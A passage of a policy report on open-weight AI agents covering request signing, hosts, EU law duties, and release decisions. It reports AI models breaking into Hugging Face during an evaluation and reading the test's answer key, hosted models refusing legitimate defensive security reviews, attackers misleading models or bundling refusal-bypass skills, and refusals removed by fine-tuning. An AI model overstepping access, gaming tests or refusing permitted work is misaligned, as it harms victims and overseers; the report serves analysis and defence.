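The service can then give a known shopping agent more access than an unknown program, or trace misconduct to the holder of a particular key. It still can't infer what the agent intends to do. Prosopo's company blog post *Web Bot Auth* (2026) notes that a verified agent may still do something the website doesn't want.

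An operator who wants no safeguards can also leave the agent's requests unsigned. A local agent that controls an ordinary browser on a home connection may look much like a person. If a service receives 10,000 unsigned requests, 9,500 from people and 500 from agents, it can't refuse them all without turning people away. Requiring a signature makes more sense on an interface meant only for programs, where people wouldn't expect access without one.

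Blocked operators can also create new keys. A service can counter this by giving unfamiliar keys very little access until they build up a record, but this burdens honest newcomers. Meunier and Major's proposal was still a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, when they last updated it on 1 September 2026. Services can't yet assume that legitimate agents will sign their requests.

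### Computing providers, model hubs and code hosts

An operator who needs a larger model than their own machine can run may rent computing power. The provider has payment details, can respond to complaints about attacks from its network, and can close the account. It normally doesn't inspect what runs inside a customer's virtual machine, and inspecting everything would expose every other customer's confidential work. Altering a model may not stand out either, because the fine-tuning attacks that O'Brien and colleagues tested were small enough to pass for ordinary jobs.

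A computing provider has the most influence over visible or large-scale misuse, such as thousands of agents attacking other systems from rented machines, and none over a compressed model running on a home computer.

Model hubs and code hosts act earlier, when someone downloads the software. They can remove malware, require an account for some downloads, add warnings and take down files. Removing malicious builds protects people who would otherwise install them by mistake. Takedowns are much less effective against someone determined to find an altered model, because other accounts often hold copies, as 10a Labs found. Copies of the leaked Claude Code source also stayed online after GitHub removed it. The host has no control over files the operator has already downloaded.

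EU law puts limited pressure on hosts. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, states in its recitals that hosting software in an open repository does not by itself amount to supplying it on the market. Under the Digital Services Act, a host can become liable for illegal material if it learns of the material and leaves it up. A model isn't illegal just because it lacks refusals, so hosts mostly decide whether to keep such a model under their own terms of use.

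### Ordinary security work by potential victims

Banks and code hosts can't protect every system an agent might attack. Owners have to protect their own systems with measures that were sensible before agents existed, such as installing security updates, requiring two-factor authentication, limiting each account's permissions and keeping backups that ordinary accounts can't delete. Owners don't need to know whether an attacker is a person or an agent to use these measures.

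Agents can increase the harm from a weak point. A person may not bother to try a stolen password on 200 small websites, but an agent can do so overnight at little expense. This makes limits on failed logins and alerts for unusual activity more useful. It also makes testing more useful, and owners can run an agent, with permission, against a separate copy of their own system to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

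A bank can pay people to watch its systems around the clock, but a village club with one shared password probably can't. A hosted service with good default protections may help small organisations more than advice about agents, because the service's security staff protect many customers at once.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Legal duties depend on a person's role. The EU AI Act mainly regulates providers, who develop AI and put it on the market, and deployers, who use AI systems in their work. Its duties for deployers don't apply to someone who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The private operator in the hard case therefore has no deployer duties, no matter how they have modified the agent. A business that runs an agent is a deployer, but most deployer duties concern high-risk uses such as recruitment and don't apply yet.

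The Act also exempts many AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not high-risk systems, prohibited uses or systems covered by its transparency rules. Those rules may apply to an agent that chats with strangers, and they generally require the provider to design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI.

Models have a separate exemption, quoted in a text on the European Commission's open-source site. If the licence allows people to use, change and share the model, and the weights and other key information are public, the provider does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or give information to companies that build on the model. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a model loses the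 exemption if it poses systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, or if the provider makes money from it. Making money includes charging for commercial use and collecting personal data in return for access, except strictly for security.

People who modify a model rarely take on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The duties for model providers began in August 2025, accompanied by the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

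For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If the original developer used 30 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the modifier would have to train on more than 10 trillion, about 33,000 times the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also gives the threshold as an absolute number, a third of 10²³ computing operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes 6 × 9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is still some 2,000 times below the threshold.

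Someone who removes a model's refusals with a short fine-tune therefore acquires no provider duties for the model. The threshold measures computing effort, so it is easy to apply and spares thousands of people who adapt models for harmless purposes. But a modification that takes very little computing can greatly change a model's safety. PPC Land calls the criterion indicative, so the Commission may have room to treat an unusual case differently. Above the threshold, most duties cover only the modification, but if the original is a systemic-risk model, the modifier must meet all the duties for such models.

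### Who must report security flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act places its main duties on manufacturers. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of Commission guidance from July, the reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most others on 11 December 2027. In December 2026, manufacturers therefore have to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, but don't yet have to meet the Act's full design requirements.

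The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw and fuller information within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. It must also inform affected users.

The European Commission notes that the Act covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a free framework is outside the Act. A company that charges for its framework counts as a manufacturer, and a company that gives one away to earn money from another product may count as one too.

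Some companies offer a paid version alongside a nearly identical free one. For the free version, they have the lighter duties of an open-source steward under the Act, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with the authorities. A private individual has no duties under the Act for a free version, but is the manufacturer of any version they charge for.

The guidance is more favorable to developers than parts of the Act. The Act's recitals treat donations above a product's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity. Orrick reports that, under the guidance, a donation link doesn't show an intention to profit, even if donations exceed those costs. The guidance isn't legally binding, so a court could take a stricter view.

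Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially becomes a manufacturer, with duties covering the part they changed, or the whole product if the change affects the security of the whole. Removing an approval gate or secret redaction could well count as a substantial modification, since the test includes whether a change significantly alters the security risk. But someone who changes a framework for their own use, or gives the modified version away non-commercially, is not a manufacturer under this rule.

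Developers also can't avoid a reporting duty by excluding a flaw from their own vulnerability policy. Nous Research no longer counts a bypass of Hermes's approval gate as a vulnerability. If it were a manufacturer under the Act, it would still have to assess whether an exploited bypass met the Act's definition.

### Compensation for defective software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain damage from defective products even if nobody was careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must bring their national laws into line by 9 December 2026. Following a correction in May, the directive applies to products first supplied after 8 December. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* and Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) both say after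 9 December, which would wrongly exclude products first supplied on the 9th.

As of June 2026, only Hungary had adopted a national law implementing the EU directive, according to Mondaq, while ten other states had published drafts. A directive doesn't normally create duties between private parties until a state puts it into national law, so a person harmed in a state that is late to do so may have to rely on older rules at first.

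The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the version awaiting signature in September 2024, doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its recitals add that source code alone is not a product. A company that builds a free framework into something it sells can be liable for the framework's defects, but the volunteers who wrote the framework can't.

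A person or business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. They can avoid liability if they prove that the defect is in a part they didn't change. An injured person can ask a court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, and if the seller refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A notice saying that users run the software at their own risk doesn't remove liability to an injured person.

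How "outside the manufacturer's control" applies to open software is unsettled. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, and an open-source licence gives everyone permission to make changes. A court might treat that permission as consent, but it seems more likely to look for approval of the particular change. The recitals take this approach to add-ons, where a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible.

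Although the directive covers software, it compensates individuals only for injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use for work. Harm from the three actions above would not usually qualify.

| Action | Typical damage | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a protected branch | A company or developer loses code | Usually no, because the data have a professional use |
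| Sending a payment | Someone loses money | No, if money is all they lose |
| Sending bulk mail | Recipients lose time or privacy | No, unless the mail leads to damage of a covered kind |

A better case would be a commercially sold agent that deletes a family's photographs because its approval gate is defective. The family could claim for the lost data unless they could restore it from a backup at no cost. If they had turned the gate off themselves, a court might reduce or refuse the compensation. Eversheds Sutherland says the directive covers data unless it is used only for professional purposes, but the recitals exclude data with any professional use.

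Victims of excluded damage can still sue under other national laws, but they usually have to show that the operator did something wrong, which can be difficult when an agent acted in a way nobody expected. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such cases but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 over whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

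The United Kingdom may follow the EU on product liability. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed in October to treat software and AI systems as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

### When an operator commits a crime

Computer misuse law applies to private operators as well as businesses. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally bypass a security measure and enter a computer system without permission, at least in cases that aren't minor. It also covers intentional interference with someone else's data or systems. An operator who tells an agent to break into a company's network is still responsible, even though the agent typed the commands.

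Cases in which the agent broke in on its own initiative are harder to decide. Micallef Grimaud identifies criminal intent as an obstacle when an AI system causes the criminal act. An operator who asked for a summary of public information and had no reason to expect an attack may lack that intent. An operator who removed every safeguard, watched the agent attack a system and let it continue is in a weaker position.

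In the UK, recklessness can be enough for the offence of impairing a computer, but the person must know that the act is unauthorised. Turning off an approval gate on one's own machine isn't an offence under these laws, although it could be evidence about what the operator foresaw.

Server-side controls can help a prosecutor show that the operator knew an action was forbidden, for example if the code host blocked a force push and the operator then used a key stolen from an administrator to get around the block.

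The 2013 directive puts developers at risk more narrowly, only if they distribute a program designed or adapted mainly for attacks and intend others to use it for that purpose. A general agent framework would be unlikely to meet both conditions, even without an approval gate, though a stolen-password tool disguised as an "unlocked" agent probably would.

### Duties by role in December 2026

The table gives the usual position under EU law. A person can have more than one role, and data-protection, contract and other national laws may add duties.

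| Role | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive | Computer misuse law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who publishes a free framework | Often exempt; transparency duties possible | No duties | Not liable | Liable for distributing attack tools with criminal intent |
| Company that sells an agent | Provider duties that depend on the use | Must report exploited flaws and severe incidents; most other duties start in December 2027 | Liable for covered damage without proof of fault | The same |
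| Person who alters a model and gives it away | Usually no provider duties for the model | No duties without commercial activity | Not liable without commercial activity | The same |
| Business that sells a substantially modified framework | Provider duties that depend on the use | A manufacturer's duties for what it changed, or for the whole product | Liable as a manufacturer, except for defects in unchanged parts | The same |
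| Business that runs an agent | Deployer duties that depend on the use | No duties as a user | Usually not liable, unless it developed the agent for its own use | Liable for intentional attacks |
| Private operator | No deployer duties for personal use | No duties as a user | Usually not liable | Liable for intentional attacks |

Most of these duties fall on people who supply software as a business. An operator who downloads free software and changes it at home has almost no obligations before causing harm. Afterwards, criminal law and ordinary claims for damages can apply.

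### Offline harm and unidentified operators

An agent can search files already on the machine for blackmail material, forge a document or write malicious code without a network connection. No outside service, such as a bank or code host, then receives a request it could refuse. The law still forbids many of these acts, but the authorities may never learn of them. Another person may be able to intervene if the operator later sends the threat, uses the document or releases the code, but may have no chance if the operator uses the result privately or hands it over in person. Filtering a model's training data before release is one of the few measures that could still limit what the agent can do.

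A branch rule, a revoked key or a bank's confirmation stops even an operator whom nobody can identify, because these checks work without knowing who the operator is. But a lawsuit or prosecution needs a defendant, and banning an account achieves little if the same person can open another the next day. Even an operator whose name is known may live in a country that won't help foreign investigators. Victims may then have to bear the loss themselves, and potential victims can't rely on the threat of punishment to deter such an operator.

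## Deciding whether to release or adopt open-weight agent tools

Once an operator has a model's weights and needs no outside service, hardly anyone else can intervene. This makes earlier decisions more important, when developers decide whether to publish a model or framework, organisations whether to adopt it, and policymakers whether to restrict it. All three can use marginal risk as their standard, which is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it.

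### What to compare a release with

Even without a release, people can do harm with other open models, hosted models, ordinary hacking software and their own skills. A release adds risk if it lets someone do harm they couldn't do before, or makes harm cheaper, faster or harder to trace.

By this standard, publishing a framework usually adds less than publishing a model. The loop that connects a model to its tools is ordinary code, and one developer rewrote the core of Claude Code overnight. Training a leading model takes computing power that very few people have, so publishing its weights gives most people something they could not have made.

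The effect of a release also depends on timing. If a competitor would publish an equally capable model three months later, the release mostly gives people access three months sooner. But every developer can use this argument, and it relies on a guess about what competitors will do.

Assessing only the marginal risk of each release can also hide a gradual increase in total risk. Suppose five releases in a row each raise the number of successful attacks by 10%. Together they raise it by 61%, although each developer can truthfully say that its own release added only 10%. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning when they assessed gpt-oss. A policymaker can guard against this by comparing each new model with the models available on a fixed date as well as with the previous release.

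### Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2

The clearest case for open weights in 2026 came from Hugging Face. In July, AI agents broke into part of the systems that run its platform. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

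At first, Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the incident happened during an evaluation of its own models. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models reached the production database and read the answer key to the test they were taking.

The investigators wanted AI agents to help them work through a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first sent the material to hosted models, but it contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

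Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days, and that neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left its systems.

The company has an interest in this conclusion because its business depends on people sharing open models, but its account is specific. The company also says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

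GLM-5.2 did this work without any reported change to its refusals, so defenders may not need an altered model. They should still run the agent in a sandbox without working credentials, because an attack log could contain a prompt injection.

### Andrew Ng's security review

In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026), computer scientist and Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng describes a more ordinary case that involved no attack. His team tried to get a security review of OpenWorker, its own open-source agent, from Claude Code with Fable 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex mapped possible lines of attack, then refused to go further. Claude Code apparently tried to continue with a less capable model.

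The team switched to OpenWorker itself, running on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Ng says this let them complete the review and gain confidence in their system's security. He argues that refusing to look for flaws in someone's own code has no security benefit, since an attacker may find them first. Security officers have made the same complaint to him.

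Ng was promoting OpenWorker when he wrote this, and he doesn't say how many flaws the open models found. He also doesn't report trying the less capable model that Claude Code offered, which might have been good enough. His case shows that refusals slowed down a legitimate team, but it is harder to say whether they left its software less secure.

A provider also has a reason to hesitate, because OpenWorker's code is public and a request to find its flaws could come from anyone. The provider would have to verify that the requester maintains the project, which it can do through an application process but not from the prompt alone.

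### Inspection and continued access

Open code lets outsiders check safeguards, as Dai and colleagues did. Open weights are less transparent because nobody can tell by reading them what the model will refuse, so an adopter still has to test it. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to weights (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

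A downloaded model also stays available. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government allowed only citizens to access Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Ng's team was using Fable 5 again later that summer, but a business that relied on the model would have had to find a substitute in the meantime. This advantage applies only to a copy the operator holds, so a company that uses GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's servers can lose access in the same way.

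### Misuse of open frameworks and models

The same permanence is the main argument against release. As AISI points out, a developer can't withdraw published weights. Training a model to resist tampering can slow people who try to alter it, but hasn't reliably stopped them.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented an attacker who used Hermes with a DeepSeek model in May 2026. The attacker gave the agent tasks over Telegram, and it searched for vulnerable systems, fetched attack code and tried it without further instructions. It sampled 100 of about 25,000 systems running one program and found three with vulnerable versions. The targets' settings blocked every automated attack that Unit 42 could reconstruct. The attacker's manual attacks took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems.

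Hermes has an approval gate, so Unit 42's claim that it has no built-in safety layer is inaccurate. The gate would not have protected the targets, though, because the operator wanted the attacks to happen.

In August, the Israeli security company Dream described an attack on Taiwan's government by people who had built their system on Hermes and OpenClaw. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the attackers took more than 2,500 personnel records. Their system also scanned government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. The attackers misled the models about the purpose of the work, so the models apparently still had refusals, but these failed to prevent the attack.

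SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* calls the attack fully autonomous in its title, but Dream called it near-autonomous and said that it took careful tuning by people. Dream's account fits an assessment in Lawfare from earlier in the year that open-weight models speed up expert attackers but cannot run whole campaigns on request.

Neither the attack Unit 42 described nor the Taiwan attack is clear evidence of misuse with a local model. The attacker in Unit 42's case reached DeepSeek through the company's own servers, so the company could have seen the requests. CyberScoop doesn't specify where the models in the Taiwan attack ran. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a closed developer.

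How these cases came to light suggests that misuse of local models would be hard to count. Unit 42 found its attacker because the agent had accidentally put the operator's files on the open internet, and Dream worked from an archive it found online. Without relying on such a leak, OpenAI's own systems refused requests from an account probably linked to Unit 42's attacker, flagged the repeated attempts and disabled the account before Unit 42 shared its findings. Nobody would have been watching a local model in this way, so the number of public cases is weak evidence of how common local misuse is.

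### How far open models lag behind

The risk a new open model adds depends partly on how it compares with the best closed models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on that score was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

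AISI tested hacking ability in July. Its short tasks cover skills such as finding flaws and analysing programs. Its longer tests simulate attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2: 4 months; DeepSeek V4-Pro: 5 months |
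| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2: just under 7 months; DeepSeek V4-Pro: probably more than 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | GLM-5.3: 6 to 7 months |

From its own results, AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, uses a different index and a newer model, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again. AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. They also had no active defenders.

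Measuring how far open models trail closed ones in months can understate the difference in ability. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the attack work.

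DeepSeek's lower price narrows the gap somewhat. Among tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, using the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of saving changes who is at risk. Defenders used to assume that expert attackers would spend their time only on valuable targets, but an agent that tries thousands can be profitable even if it rarely succeeds.

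### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction on a hosted model keeps an ability away from unsupervised users only until an open model has the same ability. If open models are L months behind hosted ones, and the restriction begins s months after the hosted model's launch, it works for L − s months.

| Restriction begins | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 4 months | 7 months |
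| 2 months after launch | 2 months | 5 months |
| 5 months after launch | None | 2 months |

AISI found unusually large jumps in hacking ability in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would reach the same level between August and November, but AISI warns against predicting this because its measurements don't show whether open developers can repeat those jumps as quickly.

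The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. The post also notes that outside companies may run open models badly in private tests, which would exaggerate the difference. The correction applies less clearly to AISI's estimate, because AISI uses its own tasks.

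The lag is also longer for someone limited to a home computer. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 377 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading models within a year. A restriction may therefore delay a lone operator with a home computer several months longer than a group that can rent servers.

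These months help only if defenders use them. Suppose a hospital takes three months to install an important update on all its systems. Four months would allow one full round of updates, and seven would allow two. If the restriction also applies to the hospital's security staff, they lose the strongest tool for finding flaws during that time.

### Comparing the release options

Between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, developers have several options.

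| Option | Argument for it | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Z.ai: trusted partners can test the model first | The developer loses control once the weights are out |
| Safer defaults | IMDA: operators need protection from permissive settings | OpenClaw's maintainers: fewer prompts are a deliberate choice for users |
| Withholding data or components | O'Brien and colleagues: missing knowledge is harder to restore than refusals are to remove | Zhuo and colleagues: attackers can develop the abilities independently |
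| Vetted access for defenders | OpenAI and Anthropic: only registered organisations get the strongest hacking abilities | Ng and Hugging Face: hosted models turned away legitimate defenders |

Z.ai tried **staged release** in August, when it announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments while the company tested its safeguards. Z.ai wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the weights after release.

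A two-week delay is short compared with a lag of six to seven months, and few organisations could find, fix and install updates for many flaws in two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's weights were still unavailable. The delay could still have been worthwhile if testing had found a reason to cancel the release, because a developer cannot take weights back after publishing them.

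By Z.ai's own count, its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws in software including the Linux kernel, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. The company also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. A scanning service helps defenders whether or not the weights are public, so it is a stronger argument for giving defenders access than for open release.

According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the main model's licence requires hosting businesses with revenue above $10 billion over twelve months to pass a Z.ai security review before commercial use. This condition probably won't stop attackers, who are unlikely to run such a business or respect the licence.

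Safer defaults mainly help people who never change the settings. A framework developer can ship with approvals turned on, commands running in a container and strangers denied access. These defaults don't stop a deliberate attacker, but they take the developer little effort, and experienced users can still change them. If approval prompts annoy people, that is a reason to prefer isolation, which doesn't require the user to respond.

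**Withholding training data** works less well for hacking than for specialised knowledge, because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew more than planned, and the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, states that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Leaving out that training probably wouldn't remove the ability altogether.

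Components are easier to withhold. Unit 42 found that the attacker's copy of Hermes included a bundled skill for bypassing models' refusals. If developers left such a skill out of the standard package, people could still write their own, but the framework would no longer supply it to every user. An assessor who finds one in an installation should first check whether it came with the installed version of the framework.

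**Vetted access** lets known defenders use the full abilities of a hosted model, while the provider keeps its records and can end the access. It could have solved Ng's problem if his team had registered in advance. It would have solved only part of Hugging Face's problem, because the attack data and credentials would still have gone to an outside company. A small organisation may also fail to qualify, or may not realise it needs access until an attack has begun.

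David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, objects to limits on hosted models. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as seeing "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue." He said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. His argument is strong for tasks Kimi K3 can handle, since a determined attacker can use that model instead, but it doesn't extend to the hardest exploits, where the July test showed a large gap.

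OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with hacking skills close to those of the leading models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Sacks accuses the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. OpenAI does compete with Z.ai, but its commercial interest doesn't show whether Brockman's warning is right.

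Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, and Papadatos of SaferAI disagree about who gains more from open release. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Delangue says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week as a ransomware group can. The July investigation supports Delangue's view when the defender is a technology company with its own AI staff and hardware. Most organisations are more like the hospital in Papadatos's example, and they would benefit mainly through software and security services that others keep up to date for them.

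### The decision for each party

A model developer should test what an attacker could do with the release after removing its refusals and training it further, and compare the result with the best models already available. The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. In Z.ai's own ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for the closed Claude Mythos 5, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 added a good deal compared with Kimi K3, though it seems to add little compared with Mythos 5. Kimi K3 is the fairer comparison because Mythos 5 isn't an option for someone who wants no provider watching.

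Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Without the same test on Kimi K3, we can't tell how much of this capability was new. Based on these figures, a longer period of vetted access would have been better than two weeks, though another developer might have published a similar model in the meantime.

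Open publication is easier for a framework developer to defend, because other frameworks already exist, a capable attacker can write one, and users can inspect the published code. The developer's choice of defaults and bundled skills probably affects more people than the decision to publish.

An organisation that adopts a model whose weights are already public adds almost nothing to what attackers can do. It should compare the risks the local agent would pose to its own staff, customers and data with those of the hosted agent it would otherwise use. Running the agent locally gives it privacy and access that a provider can't withdraw, but it loses the provider's filters and monitoring, so it has to supply its own isolation, logs and updates.

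Many organisations could use a hosted agent with locked settings for ordinary work and keep a tested open-weight model for incidents and confidential material. The open-weight model would run on a separate machine without working credentials. If the hardware would be too expensive for occasional use, they could arrange in advance to rent capacity, although their data would then leave their premises.

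For a policymaker, the sooner open models match hosted ones, the weaker the case for restricting hosted models alone. A restriction that provides four months' delay may be worthwhile if vetted defenders keep access and use the time to fix serious flaws. If nobody is fixing them, it mostly postpones the problem and sends legitimate users to open models.

Restricting open models would address the gap more directly but have greater drawbacks. It would take away the benefits that Hugging Face and Ng describe, and a national rule would not bind a developer in Beijing or remove copies already in circulation. In the United States, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risk. The Next Web reported that it did not cover open models at the time. In August, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

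Governments could start with testing, which requires no ban. AISI and CAISI have tested Chinese open models, and CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though well behind the strongest closed US models (CAISI). Defenders can learn what to prepare for from tests done after publication. To influence the release, the institutes would need access beforehand, which a foreign developer would have to agree to provide. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that one such developer was willing to let selected outsiders examine a model first.
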